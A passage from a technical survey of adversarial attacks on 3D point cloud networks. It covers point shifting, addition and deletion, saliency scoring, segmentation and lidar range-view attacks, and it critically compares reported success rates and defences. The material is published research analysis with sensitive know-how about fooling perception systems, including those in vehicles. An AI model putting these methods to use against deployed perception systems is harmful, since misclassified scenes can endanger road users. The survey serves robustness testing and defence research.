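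The four corners of a unit square are four separate pieces at r = 0. At r = 0.5, half the length of a side, the four sides appear and join the corners into one piece with a loop around the middle. At r = 0.707, half the diagonal, triangles fill the loop. The loop is therefore the point (0.5, 0.707) in the diagram, with a lifetime of 0.207. If one corner moves from (1, 1) to (1.1, 1), the longest side grows to 1.1, so the loop appears at 0.55 and vanishes at 0.711, and its lifetime falls to 0.16. In three dimensions, points spread over a football also produce a hollow. Features with long lifetimes usually belong to the object's real shape, while short-lived ones usually come from accidental gaps between samples.

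*Topo-ADV* adds two terms based on the persistence diagram to a margin loss. The first passes all births and lifetimes through a small network and compares the output with the output for the original cloud. The second sums the 50 longest lifetimes in each dimension. The attack first shortens these lifetimes to destroy existing features, then lengthens them to create new ones. Other penalties limit Chamfer distance, changes in normals and curvature, and differences between the shifts of neighbouring points. After each gradient step, the attack removes the part of the shift along the normal, as Huang and colleagues do, and limits each point's movement to 0.55.

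The results give little evidence that the topology terms help the attack succeed. On ModelNet40, the attack succeeded 99.86% of the time on PointNet and 100% on DGCNN. The classification loss alone achieved 99.19% on PointNet, and adding the topology terms gave 99.09%. The full objective gives topology a weight of 0.001, compared with 10 for classification and 5 for geometry. The first topology term is also printed with the wrong sign, so minimising it reduces the difference between the two diagrams' representations, which the term is meant to increase.

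To show that the topology changed, *Topo-ADV* measures the entropy of the lifetimes, which is high when many features have similar lifetimes. The entropy hardly changed for pieces and loops but fell by about 1.49 for hollows. The paper counts any difference in entropy as a change in topology, a test that almost any shift would pass. It gives no figures for other attacks.

*Topo-ADV* tests perturbation limits of 0.55, 0.75 and 1.0, and even the smallest is more than half the radius of an object in the unit ball. The attack has the best score on uniformity, the evenness of the point spacing, with 0.0121 on PointNet compared with 0.2883 for HiT-ADV, although no term in its loss rewards even spacing. The paper's scores for the ten older attacks are identical to those Lou and colleagues published, so the gap may come from a difference in how the two papers compute uniformity. On CSD, the attack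 ranked third of eleven on PointNet but second to last on DGCNN.

### Filters and viewers

Published tests disagree on how well these attacks work against outlier removal. The table shows the success rates three papers report on PointNet after filtering. Wen and colleagues deleted 1% of the points and ran targeted attacks, while the other two papers used untargeted attacks.

| Attack | Tested by Wen and colleagues | Tested by Huang and colleagues | Tested by Lou and colleagues |
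|---|---|---|---|
| Xiang and colleagues | 1.42% | 12.0% | 24.25% |
| GeoA³ | 83.47% | 69.6% | 18.76% |
| Shape-invariant attack | not tested | 97.4% | 50.20% |
| HiT-ADV | not tested | not tested | 87.86% |

Each paper's own attack ranks first in its column. Different settings for the filter and the older attacks can explain the spread, so ranking the attacks requires rerunning them all with one filter. *3D-ANC* (2025), which promotes its own defence, reports that DGCNN correctly classified 4.8% of GeoA³ clouds without a defence, 24.3% after outlier removal and 61.4% after a diffusion model had cleaned them.

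The attacks ranked differently again against adversarially trained networks. In the tests of Huang and colleagues, the shape-invariant attack fooled an adversarially trained PointNet in 90.0% of cases, compared with 99.6% for GeoA³ and 94.8% for the attack of Xiang and colleagues. Lou and colleagues found that HiT-ADV succeeded in 99.76% of cases against such a network, which had been trained on independent point shifts but not on smooth deformations.

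Of the four papers that introduce these attacks, only Wen and colleagues' includes a test with viewers, who were asked only which of two attacks looked closer to the original. Huang and colleagues infer invisibility from distances and pictures. In their abstract, Lou and colleagues present the eye's insensitivity to complicated regions as a finding, but in the body of the paper they call it an intuition and report no experiment. *Rethinking Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks on Point Cloud Classification* also relies on pictures when it judges HiT-ADV's deformations to be visible. *Topo-ADV* treats even spacing as a sign of plausibility on the assumption that people notice irregular density, which it does not test either.

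### A new shape or a new sample

Sliding points along a surface gives a new sample of the same object, while moving them along the normal changes its shape. Wen and colleagues separate the two kinds of movement because resampling the surface would easily undo an attack that only rearranged the points.

The shape-invariant attack is a resampling attack by design, though it lifts points slightly off the surface where it curves. Surprisingly, *Topo-ADV* is also a resampling attack. Sliding points along a surface cannot add or close a hole in the object, so most of the change in the persistence diagram must come from the sampling. HiT-ADV changes the shape, while GeoA³ and GSDA let the optimiser determine the balance between resampling and changing the shape.

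Published distances can show some of this balance. When points slide past their neighbours, the two-way squared Chamfer distance stays below its maximum of 2‖δ‖²/n, so a value far below that limit is a sign of resampling. The figures below are for four attacks on PCT in *Rethinking Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks on Point Cloud Classification*, all of which succeeded every time. The limits assume that the paper uses the two-way squared formula.

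| Attack | L2 | Hausdorff distance | Chamfer distance | Limit on Chamfer distance from L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoA³ | 2.10 | 0.0089 | 0.00088 | 0.0086 |
| GSDA | 2.12 | 0.0104 | 0.00066 | 0.0088 |
| Shape-invariant attack | 0.87 | 0.0249 | 0.0011 | 0.0015 |
| HiT-ADV | 1.72 | 0.0518 | 0.0072 | 0.0058 |

GeoA³ and GSDA reach only about a tenth of their limits, so much of their movement is resampling. HiT-ADV can slightly exceed its limit because the limit is computed from the average L2 size, and a few clouds with large changes raise the average of the squares. The shape-invariant attack comes close to its limit because the test detects only long slides, and most of this attack's slides are shorter than the gap between points.

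Wen and colleagues also built a version of GeoA³ that aims to change the shape itself. After every gradient step, it finds the original point nearest to each changed point and keeps only the part of the displacement along that original point's normal. A penalty for uneven spacing discourages changes that merely crowd points together. To test the attack, they reconstructed a solid surface from each adversarial cloud and sampled a new cloud from it. The attack still succeeded in 19.65% of cases on PointNet, 11.20% on PointNet++ and 8.24% on DGCNN. The attack of Tsai and colleagues, which also targets solid objects, reached 14.78%, 6.24% and 4.17%.

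They then 3D-printed and scanned 15 of the objects that had survived this test, and 11 of the scans still fooled PointNet. Since all 15 had already survived the test, the success rate for all attacked objects would be closer to 14% if the same share survived printing. Lou and colleagues prepared HiT-ADV for printing by resampling the cloud before every step and rotating, scaling and moving it to the position least favourable to the attack. They show a printed object that fooled the classifier after scanning but report no success rate.

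## Adding and deleting points

An attacker can also add or delete points without moving the others. *Rethinking Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Point Clouds from a Compact Subspace Perspective* (2026) notes that shifting points has received more attention than adding or deleting them. Much of the detailed evidence on adding and deleting therefore comes from papers first posted between 2018 and 2022.

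### Where to put a new point

An attacker who adds 100 points has to choose 300 coordinates, and the original cloud does not limit any of them. Xiang and colleagues consider this space too large to search directly. Gradient-based optimisation is also hard to start, because a new point inside PointNet's upper-bound shape does not supply the maximum for any feature and so has zero gradient. A new point far outside the shape changes the output but is obviously out of place.

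Their method, which they call initialize-and-shift, starts the new points where they already matter:

1. Find the critical points of the object, which supply PointNet's pooled maxima.
2. Place copies at the same coordinates. The shape of the cloud and the network's output stay the same.
3. Move the copies, and only the copies, to minimise the same sum as in their shifting attack, a classification loss plus λ times a distance.
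4. Discard the copies that have barely moved, because they do not change the shape.

A copy of a critical point has the same maximum value as the original for at least one feature, so a small move in the right direction raises that feature. However, some software passes the whole gradient to only one of the points tied for a maximum, so an implementation may have to shift the copies slightly before the first step.

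The paper recommends starting from the critical points "of the target". When the attack adds scattered points, "the target" must mean the attacked object rather than the class the attacker wants, because step 4 measures how far each copy has moved from an existing point. The attack uses the critical points of the target class when it adds whole clusters.

Xiang and colleagues tested this attack on the same 2,250 object and target pairs they had used for shifting points, once with Hausdorff distance as the penalty and once with Chamfer distance. Both versions succeeded on every pair. The distances below are squared.

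| Class pair | Hausdorff distance | Points added | Chamfer distance | Points added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 0.0003 | 93 | 0.000031 | 58 |
| Average | 0.0105 | 88 | 0.00027 | 51 |
| Hardest | 0.0210 | 99 | 0.00072 | 49 |

The counts of added points include only those that are critical in the finished cloud and lie more than 0.01 from the object. This is reasonable for PointNet, where the other added points have little or no effect, but it would understate the number needed against a network that averages over its points.

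The square root of 0.0105 is about 0.10, or 26 cm on the car from the earlier examples. Chamfer distance gives fewer added points, but the farthest ones lie farther from the object. In the distributions that Xiang and colleagues plot, the farthest added point is 0.18 from the object under the Hausdorff penalty (46 cm on the car) and 0.42 under the Chamfer penalty (1.07 m). They suggest combining the two penalties and choosing the weights to suit the attack.

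### Clusters and miniature airplanes

Scattered extra points look like sensor noise. Xiang and colleagues also tried a harder version, in which the attacker may add only one, two or three compact shapes. For ball-like clusters they minimise

f(x′) + λ · Σ (D_far(Sᵢ) + μ · D_C(S₀, Sᵢ)),

where f is the classification loss, S₀ is the original object and Sᵢ is the i-th cluster. D_far is the largest distance between any two points of a cluster, so it keeps the cluster small. D_C is the one-way squared Chamfer distance from the cluster to the object, which draws the cluster towards the surface. The weight μ is 0.1, and a five-step search sets λ.

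Points that must stay together easily get stuck near where they start, so the starting position matters more than it does for scattered points. The attack takes it from the class it wants the network to report:

1. Pick eight objects of the target class and take from each the 32 points that supply the most pooled features.
2. Run DBSCAN on these 256 points. This algorithm groups closely packed points and sets isolated ones aside.
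3. Keep the largest one, two or three groups, and thin or pad each to 32 points.
4. Optimise the positions of these points.

The second kind of shape is a model airplane, shrunk to three-tenths of its size, sampled at 64 points and centred on the same groups. An L2 penalty on deforming the airplane replaces the penalty on cluster size. Xiang and colleagues chose an airplane to simulate an attack with several small drones hovering around an object.

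| Shapes added | Clusters: success | Clusters: hardest class pair | Clusters: largest width | Airplanes: success | Airplanes: hardest class pair | Airplanes: L2 deformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.8% | 4% | 0.54 | 54.6% | 8% | 0.554 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 64% | 0.31 | 93.8% | 20% | 0.084 |
| 3 | 99.3% | 80% | 0.18 | 97.3% | 56% | 0.021 |

Success rates vary widely across class pairs. Each pair has 25 objects, and in the hardest pair the attack succeeded on only one object with one cluster and two with one airplane. Three clusters contain 96 points in total, about as many as the 88 scattered points of the Hausdorff version. Forcing the points into three compact groups therefore makes little difference on average, but it makes the attack fail for some objects and labels.

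An attacker who adds only one shape has to distort it badly. A single cluster is 0.54 wide on average, or 1.4 m on the car. A single airplane has an L2 deformation of 0.554 over 64 points, so each point typically shifts by 0.07, nearly a quarter of the airplane's radius of 0.3. With three airplanes the typical shift is 0.003, and the airplanes keep their form.

The measured distances suggest that the clusters do not look like balls attached to the object, as Xiang and colleagues intended. The squared Chamfer distance for three clusters is 0.1744, so if it is an average per cluster, the clusters lie roughly 0.4 from the nearest point of the object, which is about a metre on the car and 6 cm on the bottle. Using more clusters makes each one smaller but no closer to the object. Xiang and colleagues judge that clusters look better near the surface and that added airplanes arouse less suspicion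 far from it.

All of these attacks leave the original points in place, so a viewer still sees a complete bottle with something near it, and the wrong label is clearly the network's mistake. Training on ModelNet40 does little to prepare a network for such inputs, because each training cloud contains only one object.

### The fewest added points

*Minimal Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning on 3D Point Clouds* makes the number of changed points part of the quantity to minimise:

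minimise λ₁‖a‖₀ + λ₂D(P, P′) + h(P′).

The vector a has one entry per point, 1 if the attack uses that point and 0 if not, and ‖a‖₀ counts the ones. D is Chamfer or Hausdorff distance. The last term, h, is the amount by which the true class's score exceeds the highest score of any other class. It becomes 0 once any other class scores higher, so the attack is untargeted.

Problems of this form are NP-hard in general, so they have no known efficient exact solution. The paper lets each entry of a take any value between 0 and 1 and replaces the count with the sum of the entries. Each entry starts at random at either 0.0001 or 0.9999, so that it can easily move toward 0 or 1. After 250 gradient steps, the attack shifts every point whose entry is not exactly 0. To add points instead of shifting them, it appends K copies of randomly chosen points and fixes the entries of the original points at 0,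 so that only the copies can move. It then drops the copies whose entries end at 0.

The printed weights, λ₁ = 0.15 and λ₂ = 50, do not fit the printed formula. With 38 added points, the first term alone is 5.7. The paper defines the class scores as probabilities, so h cannot exceed 1, and leaving the cloud unchanged would give a lower total. The code may use raw scores in h or average the count over the cloud, and anyone reproducing the attack needs to find out which.

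The table shows addition attacks on PointNet. The second and third rows borrow their choice of points from deletion attacks.

| Attack | ModelNet40: success | ModelNet40: points added | ScanObjectNN: success | ScanObjectNN: points added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiang and colleagues, rerun as untargeted | 73.59% | 200 | 69.26% | 200 |
| Critical points | 47.64% | 118 | 57.44% | 98 |
| Points with low saliency scores | 60.96% | 89 | 60.96% | 90 |
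| The paper's own attack | 89.01% | 38 | 90.44% | 38 |

The paper's attack needs far fewer points than the others, but the size of the gap is doubtful. Xiang and colleagues succeeded every time with targeted attacks, which are harder than the untargeted ones in the rerun, so the rerun probably used weaker settings. In the saliency row, the success rate and Chamfer distance are the same for both datasets, which looks like a copying error.

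Adding 38 points works about as well as moving 36 in the same paper's shifting attack. The farthest added point is on average 0.02 from the original cloud, or 9 cm on the car scaled to the unit cube. The attack succeeds against PointNet even though the ScanObjectNN scans in this test already include background points behind and around each object.

Xiang and colleagues advise starting from critical points. In a test on ScanObjectNN, this reduced the number of changed points from 37 to 29, but it also lowered the success rate from 90.16% to 88.04% and made the Chamfer distance almost nine times as large.

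Recent attacks on small sets of points have mostly shifted them, as in the attack of Tang and colleagues. *Generating Adversarial Point Clouds Using Diffusion Model* describes its method as adding points, but the method appears to move them instead. It uses a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a shape step by step, and guides the steps with features of an object from another class. Its loss includes the average squared distance between the i-th point of the original cloud and the i-th point of the changed one, which requires both clouds to have the same number of points. Its success rate of about 90% is therefore weak evidence of how well adding points works.

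*Multimodal Robust Prompt Distillation for 3D Point Cloud Models* (2025) and Alonso and colleagues (2026) report more direct measurements. In each, at least one ordinarily trained network fell below 1% accuracy when an attack added points.

### Scoring points for deletion

A point is either in the cloud or not, so deletion has no gradient to follow. Zheng and colleagues define a point's contribution as the rise in the network's loss when that point is missing. For a cloud of 1,024 points, measuring this one point at a time takes 1,024 runs of the network. Measuring it for every set of 200 points is infeasible because there are about 10²¹⁸ such sets.

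They replace deletion with a movement that does have a gradient, a slide towards the centre of the cloud. The reasoning is that the outer points carry the shape, while every cloud has its centre in the same place, so a point there does not help to tell classes apart. To check this, they made thousands of pairs of clouds, deleting 100 points in one and moving the same 100 points to the centre in the other. PointNet gave both clouds the same label in more than 95% of the pairs. The derivation of the score then takes four steps:

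1. Let c be the point whose coordinates are the medians of x, y and z over the cloud. A median resists the pull of outliers. Let r be the distance from a point x to c.
2. If g is the gradient of the loss L at x, the slope of the loss along the line from the centre is ∂L/∂r = g · (x − c)/r. Sliding the point inwards by a small δ changes the loss by −δ · ∂L/∂r.
3. Replace r with ρ = r^(−α), where α is positive, so that ρ grows as the point moves inwards. By the chain rule, ∂L/∂ρ = −(1/α) · r^(1+α) · ∂L/∂r.
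4. Drop the constant 1/α, which is the same for every point. The saliency score is s = −r^(1+α) · ∂L/∂r.

With α = 1, the setting in the experiments, this becomes s = −r · g · (x − c). A high score means that losing the point should hurt the prediction, and a negative score means that losing it should help. If the slope stayed constant, sliding the point to the centre would raise the loss by −r · ∂L/∂r. With α = 1, the change of variable in step 3 multiplies this by r, so if two points have the same slope, the one twice as far from the centre scores four times as high.

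The four-point cloud used earlier to explain critical points shows the score at work. Its network labels a cloud "table" if the largest x exceeds the largest y. Taking "table" as correct and the loss as the largest y minus the largest x, the centre is (0.35, 0.35) and the scores are:

| Point | Gradient g | Distance r | Score s | Effect of deleting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.9, 0.1) | (−1, 0) | 0.60 | 0.33 | label changes to "lamp" |
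| B (0.2, 0.8) | (0, 1) | 0.47 | −0.21 | network becomes more certain of "table" |
| C (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) | 0.21 | 0 | none |
| D (0.1, 0.2) | (0, 0) | 0.29 | 0 | none |

Both A and B are critical points, and the score tells them apart. It also goes out of date as soon as something changes. Once A is gone, C supplies the largest x, the centre moves to (0.2, 0.5), and the score of C rises from 0 to 0.09, the highest in the cloud. Zheng and colleagues therefore delete a few points at a time:

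1. Compute the gradient of the loss for the points that remain.
2. Recompute the centre and all the scores.
3. Delete the five points with the highest scores.
4. Repeat until the budget is used up, which takes 40 rounds for 200 points.

Their printed algorithm swaps the two deletion rules, so it removes the points with the lowest scores when the aim is to damage the prediction. The text and the results make clear that it should delete the points with the highest scores.

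### What deletion does to accuracy

The table gives accuracy on ModelNet40 after the deletion of 200 of 1,024 points.

| Network | Random points | Highest scores | Lowest scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 87.7% | 44.3% | 91.4% |
| PointNet++ | 88–90% | 58.5% | 91.1% |
| DGCNN | 89–91% | 64.2% | 91.3% |

Deleting points by saliency score halved PointNet's accuracy. The best strategy based on critical points, which repeatedly removes the points that supply the most pooled features, only reduced it to 58.1%. The gap was wider on 3D-MNIST, a set of point clouds made from handwritten digits, where PointNet fell to 80.0% under that strategy and to 49.2% under the saliency score. With 600 points deleted, PointNet's accuracy on ModelNet40 was close to zero, compared with over 80% for random deletion.

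Removing the points with the lowest scores raised accuracy in all three networks, and Zheng and colleagues liken this to removing noise. The procedure would not work as a filter in deployment, because the loss used to compute the scores depends on the true label, and the points it deletes are those that count against the correct label.

DGCNN lost the least accuracy, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to its use of both local and global information. However, it was less robust than PointNet to the L2-limited shifts of Alonso and colleagues.

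Two later papers reran the attack. Naderi, Dinesh and colleagues (2022), in *No-Box Attacks on 3D Point Cloud Classification*, deleted 200 of 1,024 points, ten per round. *Generating Adversarial Point Clouds Using Diffusion Model* deleted 400 of 2,048 points, the same share. The table lists the percentage of clouds each network misclassified afterwards.

| Network | Zheng and colleagues | Naderi and colleagues | *Generating Adversarial Point Clouds Using Diffusion Model* |
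|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 55.7% | 67.0% | 59.6% |
| PointNet++ | 41.5% | 38.2% | not tested |
| DGCNN | 35.8% | 43.5% | 45.9% |
| PointConv | not tested | 35.9% | 37.1% |

PointConv is a 2019 network that computes convolution weights from the positions of the points. The reruns agree with the original to within about 11 percentage points, which is good agreement for this field. In the reruns, deleting points is also a weaker attack than adding or shifting them, both of which fool ordinary networks almost every time. The undefended model in *Multimodal Robust Prompt Distillation for 3D Point Cloud Models*, for instance, kept about three-quarters of its clean accuracy after losing 200 points.

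### Challenges to the saliency score

The score assumes that the centre of a cloud is uninformative. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *InfoCons*, found that when all 1,024 points of a cloud are at the origin, PointNet labels it a guitar with 99.2% certainty. They also observe that the score selects similar, tightly grouped points in the corners of an object, whichever network is used. They argue that the factor r^(1+α) and shifting points towards the centre bias the score towards outlying points.

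The check by Zheng and colleagues does not settle the matter because it used only PointNet. In PointNet, a point at the centre rarely supplies a maximum during max pooling when the rest of the object is present. In DGCNN or PointNet++, 100 points placed at the centre form a dense neighbourhood that would not exist if they were deleted.

*InfoCons* trains a small extra network on the victim model's internal features to learn which points' features can be replaced with noise without spoiling the prediction. It ranks the remaining points as important. Li and colleagues compared the rankings by deleting the 500 highest-ranked points out of 1,024 and measuring DGCNN's accuracy on ModelNet40.

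| Ranking method | Accuracy after 500 deletions | Time per cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency score, one pass | 89.87% | 0.05 s |
| Saliency score, 20 rounds | 79.86% | 0.85 s |
| *InfoCons*, one pass | 73.50% | 0.01 s |
| *InfoCons*, 20 rounds | 63.70% | 0.29 s |
| LIME3D, 100 queries | 67.99% | 0.54 s |
| LIME3D, 1,000 queries | 45.22% | 4.54 s |

LIME3D (2022) deletes many random subsets of points, records the network's response to each, and fits a simple model that estimates the effect of every point. It did the most damage even though it uses no gradients, probably because it measures the effect of deletions directly, while the saliency score estimates it from a small shift. Full access to the weights usually helps an attacker who shifts points, but a tester who runs only the gradient version of a deletion attack can overestimate how robust a network is.

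The figures for the saliency score are hard to reconcile with earlier ones. Zheng and colleagues reduced DGCNN's accuracy to 64.2% with 200 deletions, while Li and colleagues report 79.86% after 500. Spread evenly over 20 rounds, 500 deletions would mean 25 points per round instead of five, which would weaken the attack. The victim networks may also have been trained differently. Both reruns in the previous table came closer to the original result, so the comparison probably understates how effective the saliency score can be. Li and colleagues ran deletion tests on eight networks, including the attention-based PCT and PointMLP, a 2022 network built from simple per-point layers.

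*Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (2026), a June paper on lidar detectors, also calls saliency maps based on raw gradients defective. One alternative is integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a path instead of reading it at one position. In the four-point cloud, deleting A raises the loss by 0.4, but the slope at A's starting position predicts a rise of 0.55 for the slide to the centre. The slope drops to zero once A passes x = 0.5 and C supplies the maximum instead, so averaging the slope along the whole path gives exactly 0.4.

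The score is still used despite these objections. *Integrated Simulation Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* applies saliency-guided deletion to detectors in simulated traffic and recomputes the scores after each deletion. It also uses these scores to guide where new points are inserted.

### When the evidence is gone

Unlike the other two edits, deletion can remove what makes the object recognisable. Zheng and colleagues show a bench whose label changes after it loses 5% of its points, about 51, and remark that the result can trick human vision too. They also say that people see several of their other reduced clouds as different objects, but give no count.

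The deleted points tend to lie together in one part of the object, such as the base of a lamp, and deleting 200 points can remove the entire part. For example, suppose a table has a top of 120 by 80 cm and four legs, each 70 cm long and 4 cm square. The two faces of the top have an area of 1.92 m² and the legs 0.45 m², so about 194 of 1,024 evenly spread points lie on the legs. An attacker who deletes 200 points can therefore remove all the legs and leave only the flat top. If the network no longer classifies the remaining points as a table, it is not clearly wrong.

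The Hausdorff distance from the original cloud to the changed one can detect that a table has lost its legs, but the distance in the opposite direction cannot. On a table whose points lie about 5 cm apart, random deletion usually leaves gaps of a few centimetres, while deleting the legs leaves the original position of each foot 70 cm from the nearest remaining point.

Li and colleagues also question whether the fall in accuracy measures which points matter. A larger fall may mean only that the reduced cloud no longer resembles anything in the training data, not that the missing points supported the label. In one of their examples, DGCNN mislabels a plant because its pot is missing. ModelNet40 has separate classes for plants and flower pots, and people might also disagree about how to label some of those clouds.

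Naderi and colleagues provide the best evidence on how much of the damage is specific to a network. They describe each point by 14 numbers computed from the shape alone, including its distance from the centroid, the number of points within 0.1 of it, and its distance from a weighted average of its neighbours, which is large at edges and corners. They then fit a linear regression to predict the saliency scores of PointNet, PointNet++ and DGCNN from these numbers. The attack uses the averaged weights to rank the points of a new object without running any network. The table shows the error rates after 100 deletions.

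| Network | Saliency score, full access | Shape alone | Random points |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 39.98% | 21.80% | 13.82% |
| PointNet++ | 19.72% | 17.49% | 11.67% |
| DGCNN | 25.46% | 22.07% | 10.23% |
| PointConv | 22.01% | 18.09% | 11.01% |

On the last three networks, the shape rule comes within 2 to 4 percentage points of the attack with full access. These rates include clouds that the network misclassified before the attack, so the random column is mostly ordinary error. PointConv, for instance, misclassified 11.53% of the unaltered clouds. Subtracting the random column leaves the errors that come from choosing the points well. The shape rule produces 72% of these on PointNet++, 78% on DGCNN and 64% on PointConv, which was not used to fit the weights, but only 31% on PointNet.

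Naderi and colleagues conclude that some points are critical because of the object itself, not only because of a flaw in one model. The results support this for the three later networks, where most of the extra errors come from deleting parts that matter to all of them. PointNet's extra errors come mostly from its own dependence on particular points, so they more clearly reflect a flaw in that model. However, all four networks learned from the same data and may share weaknesses that people do not have, so damage common to all of them does not prove that a person would also fail.

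Another of their experiments suggests that deleting 100 points usually leaves enough evidence to identify an object's class. Deleting the 100 points with the highest scores lowered PointConv's accuracy from 88.47% to 77.99%. IF-Defense, which rebuilds a clean surface from the remaining points before classification, raised accuracy to 84.42%, compared with 87.66% for unaltered clouds after the same treatment. In most cases, then, the remaining points still determined the class, and the network had failed to use them. IF-Defense learns from clean shapes and may fill in a part that is entirely missing, so the recovery overstates how well a viewer could identify the shape from the points alone. Filters that only remove points reduced accuracy from 77.99% to 69.34% for outlier removal and to 65.10% for random deletion of further points.

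A tester can separate the two kinds of error by showing the reduced clouds to people who do not know the labels, and counting an attack as successful only if most of them still name the right class. The attack in *Robustness of 3D Deep Learning in an Adversarial Setting* stops at the first deletion that changes the predicted label, which also keeps more of the object than deleting a fixed 200 points. The distinction between the two kinds of error matters less for safety in a vehicle, because a car that returns too few points for anyone to recognise is still on the road. In that setting, it is more useful to measure whether the network's confidence falls as points are removed, which an error count does not include.

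## Testing segmentation networks and lidar detectors

A classifier gives a cloud one label, so an attack on it either succeeds or fails. Segmentation networks label every point, and detectors return a list of boxes, each with a class, a position and a confidence score. Attacks on these models can partly succeed, so a tester has to decide which errors count. Less has also been published about attacking them. Liu and Hu (2025) observe in *Seeing is Not Believing* that attackers have mostly worked on simple object classifiers.

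### Measuring damage to a labelled scene

The intersection over union (IoU) for a class is the number of points that both the network and the true labels assign to it, divided by the number that either assigns to it. Mean IoU averages this over the classes. Suppose a network correctly labels a scan of 10,000 points, with 9,000 on the road, 950 on cars and 50 on a pedestrian. If an attack changes every pedestrian label to "road", 99.5% of the points keep the right label, but mean IoU falls from 100% to 66.5%. If it changes 500 road labels to "car" instead, accuracy falls further, to 95.0%, but mean IoU falls less, to 86.7%.

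Losing a small class can therefore lower mean IoU sharply, but less so when there are many classes. S3DIS has 13 classes, so erasing one completely lowers mean IoU by at most 7.7 percentage points.

Papers also average scores differently. The usual benchmark score is computed once over the pooled points of all scenes. In *On Adversarial Robustness of Point Cloud Semantic Segmentation*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) compute a score for each cloud and average the results, leaving out clouds with an accuracy of 30% or less. Drops measured in these two ways are not comparable, since the scores differ even before any attack. On S3DIS, the graph network ResGCN-28 scores 79.7% by the per-cloud measure, compared with a published score of 60.0%. RandLA-Net, a network that thins large clouds by random sampling, scores 51.4%, compared with a published 70.0%.

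### A loss for every point

To degrade a whole scene, Xu and colleagues add up how far the true label of each point is ahead of its strongest rival:

Σᵢ max(0, Zᵢ,ᵧ − maxⱼ≠ᵧ Zᵢ,ⱼ),

where Zᵢ,ⱼ is the network's raw score for class j at point i, and y is the true class of that point. A point that already has a wrong label adds nothing, so the attack concentrates on the points that are still right. The usual training loss has no such cut-off and can waste much of the budget on points that are already wrong. The printed formulas and algorithm tell the attacker to raise this sum, which would make the correct labels more secure. The attack worked, so the code presumably lowers it.

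In the second attack, object hiding, the attacker chooses a set of points and a false label for them, for example to make the network label a board as a wall. Success is the share of the chosen points that the network gives the false label. Xu and colleagues found that board to wall was among the easier pairs.

The labels of untouched points can change too. PointNet uses the same pooled features to label every point, so moving one critical point can alter labels anywhere in the cloud. In networks that group neighbours, the effect spreads outwards layer by layer. The hiding loss doesn't prevent this, so Xu and colleagues also measure accuracy and IoU on the points outside the chosen set, which they call "out-of-band" scores. An attacker who wants only the board to disappear needs these scores to stay high.

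*Explaining 3D Point Cloud Semantic Segmentation Models Through Adversarial Attacks* (2025) applies a stricter version of this idea to find which inputs a class depends on. Its attack sets the loss to zero for every point outside the class, and the gradient to zero for every point and feature except those it is currently changing.

### Colour and coordinates indoors

Xu and colleagues attacked S3DIS clouds of 4,096 points, each with nine input values, including colour. With full access to the weights, they altered the colours using two attacks. The first was a version of PGD with 50 steps and a fixed limit on the size of the changes. The second was a version of Carlini and Wagner's method with up to 1,000 steps and a penalty on the size of the changes. The table gives mean IoU, averaged over clouds. The random noise had about the same L2 size as the second attack's changes.

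| Network | No attack | Random noise | Fixed limit, 50 steps | Penalty, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet++ | 70.7% | 70.0% | 16.1% | 8.9% |
| ResGCN-28 | 79.7% | 73.2% | 30.1% | 3.5% |
| RandLA-Net | 51.4% | 44.8% | 31.2% | 3.0% |

The gap between the last two columns is weak evidence of which method is better, because one had 20 times as many steps. The stronger attack reduced accuracy to 7% to 8% for all three networks, but it might have reduced it further if the test didn't end an attack once accuracy drops below 7.6%, the level of random guessing among 13 classes.

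On ResGCN-28, the colour changes had an average L2 size of 4.30, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over all points, that is about 10 of 255 brightness levels per channel, or about 5 if the reported figure is a sum of squares, as in the paper's distance formula.

Xu and colleagues also compared colour with coordinates on ResGCN-28, counting how many of the 4,096 points each attack changed.

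| Inputs changed | Fixed limit: points changed | Fixed limit: accuracy | Penalty: points changed | Penalty: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1,130 | 12.1% | 1,635 | 9.0% |
| Coordinates | 2,994 | 16.5% | 4,065 | 27.6% |
| Both | 2,407 | 31.1% | 2,519 | 12.6% |

They conclude that colour is the more vulnerable input, and attribute the difference to neighbour lists. In a sample from S3DIS, an attack on coordinates replaced more than 88% of the points in the neighbourhoods, so the gradient had been computed for neighbourhoods that no longer existed. DGCNN has the same switching problem on a smaller scale.

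The combined attack in the last row did worse than the attack on colour alone, even though an attacker who may change both inputs can always leave the coordinates alone. The optimisation was therefore at least partly at fault, and the coordinate results may also understate what an attacker could do. *Explaining 3D Point Cloud Semantic Segmentation Models Through Adversarial Attacks* independently found that fooling most architectures took large coordinate changes but much smaller colour changes, and that they were most sensitive to green and least to red.

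Scanners on cars measure intensity instead of colour. Networks that take intensity as an input could depend on it in the same way, and a test that changes only the coordinates would miss this.

### Driving scenes

Scenes can also be very large. A cloud in the outdoor dataset Semantic3D covers 160 by 240 m and has more than 100 million points, of which RandLA-Net processes only a random sample. Xu and colleagues reduced RandLA-Net's accuracy on Semantic3D from 98.25% to 16%. Because the sampling is random, a tester should check an altered scene on several new samples, not only the one used to craft the perturbation.

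In a lidar scan, the spacing between points grows with distance. If a scanner records 1,024 directions per turn, neighbouring points on a surface facing it are about 6 cm apart at 10 m and 37 cm at 60 m. A 10 cm shift moves a point past its neighbour at 10 m but hardly disturbs the pattern at 60 m. *Robust Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for 3D Point Cloud Segmentation* (2025) therefore moves distant points more than near ones when it alters driving scenes.

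Many driving networks take a range view as input instead of a list of points. A range view is an image with one row per laser beam and one column per horizontal direction. Gkillas, Kapsali and colleagues (2026) attacked such networks in *LiDAR-SHIELD* by changing this image directly. The table gives the mean IoU of LENet, a 2022 network, on the street scenes of SemanticKITTI and the campus scenes of SemanticPOSS.

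| Attack | Limit | SemanticKITTI | SemanticPOSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 64.7% | 52.7% |
| PGD, L2 | 3 | 50.1% | 39.8% |
| PGD, L2 | 9 | 41.7% | 34.4% |
| PGD, L∞ | 0.1 | 43.9% | 35.5% |
| PGD, L∞ | 0.3 | 38.3% | 29.1% |
| PGD, L∞ | 0.5 | 34.7% | 28.8% |
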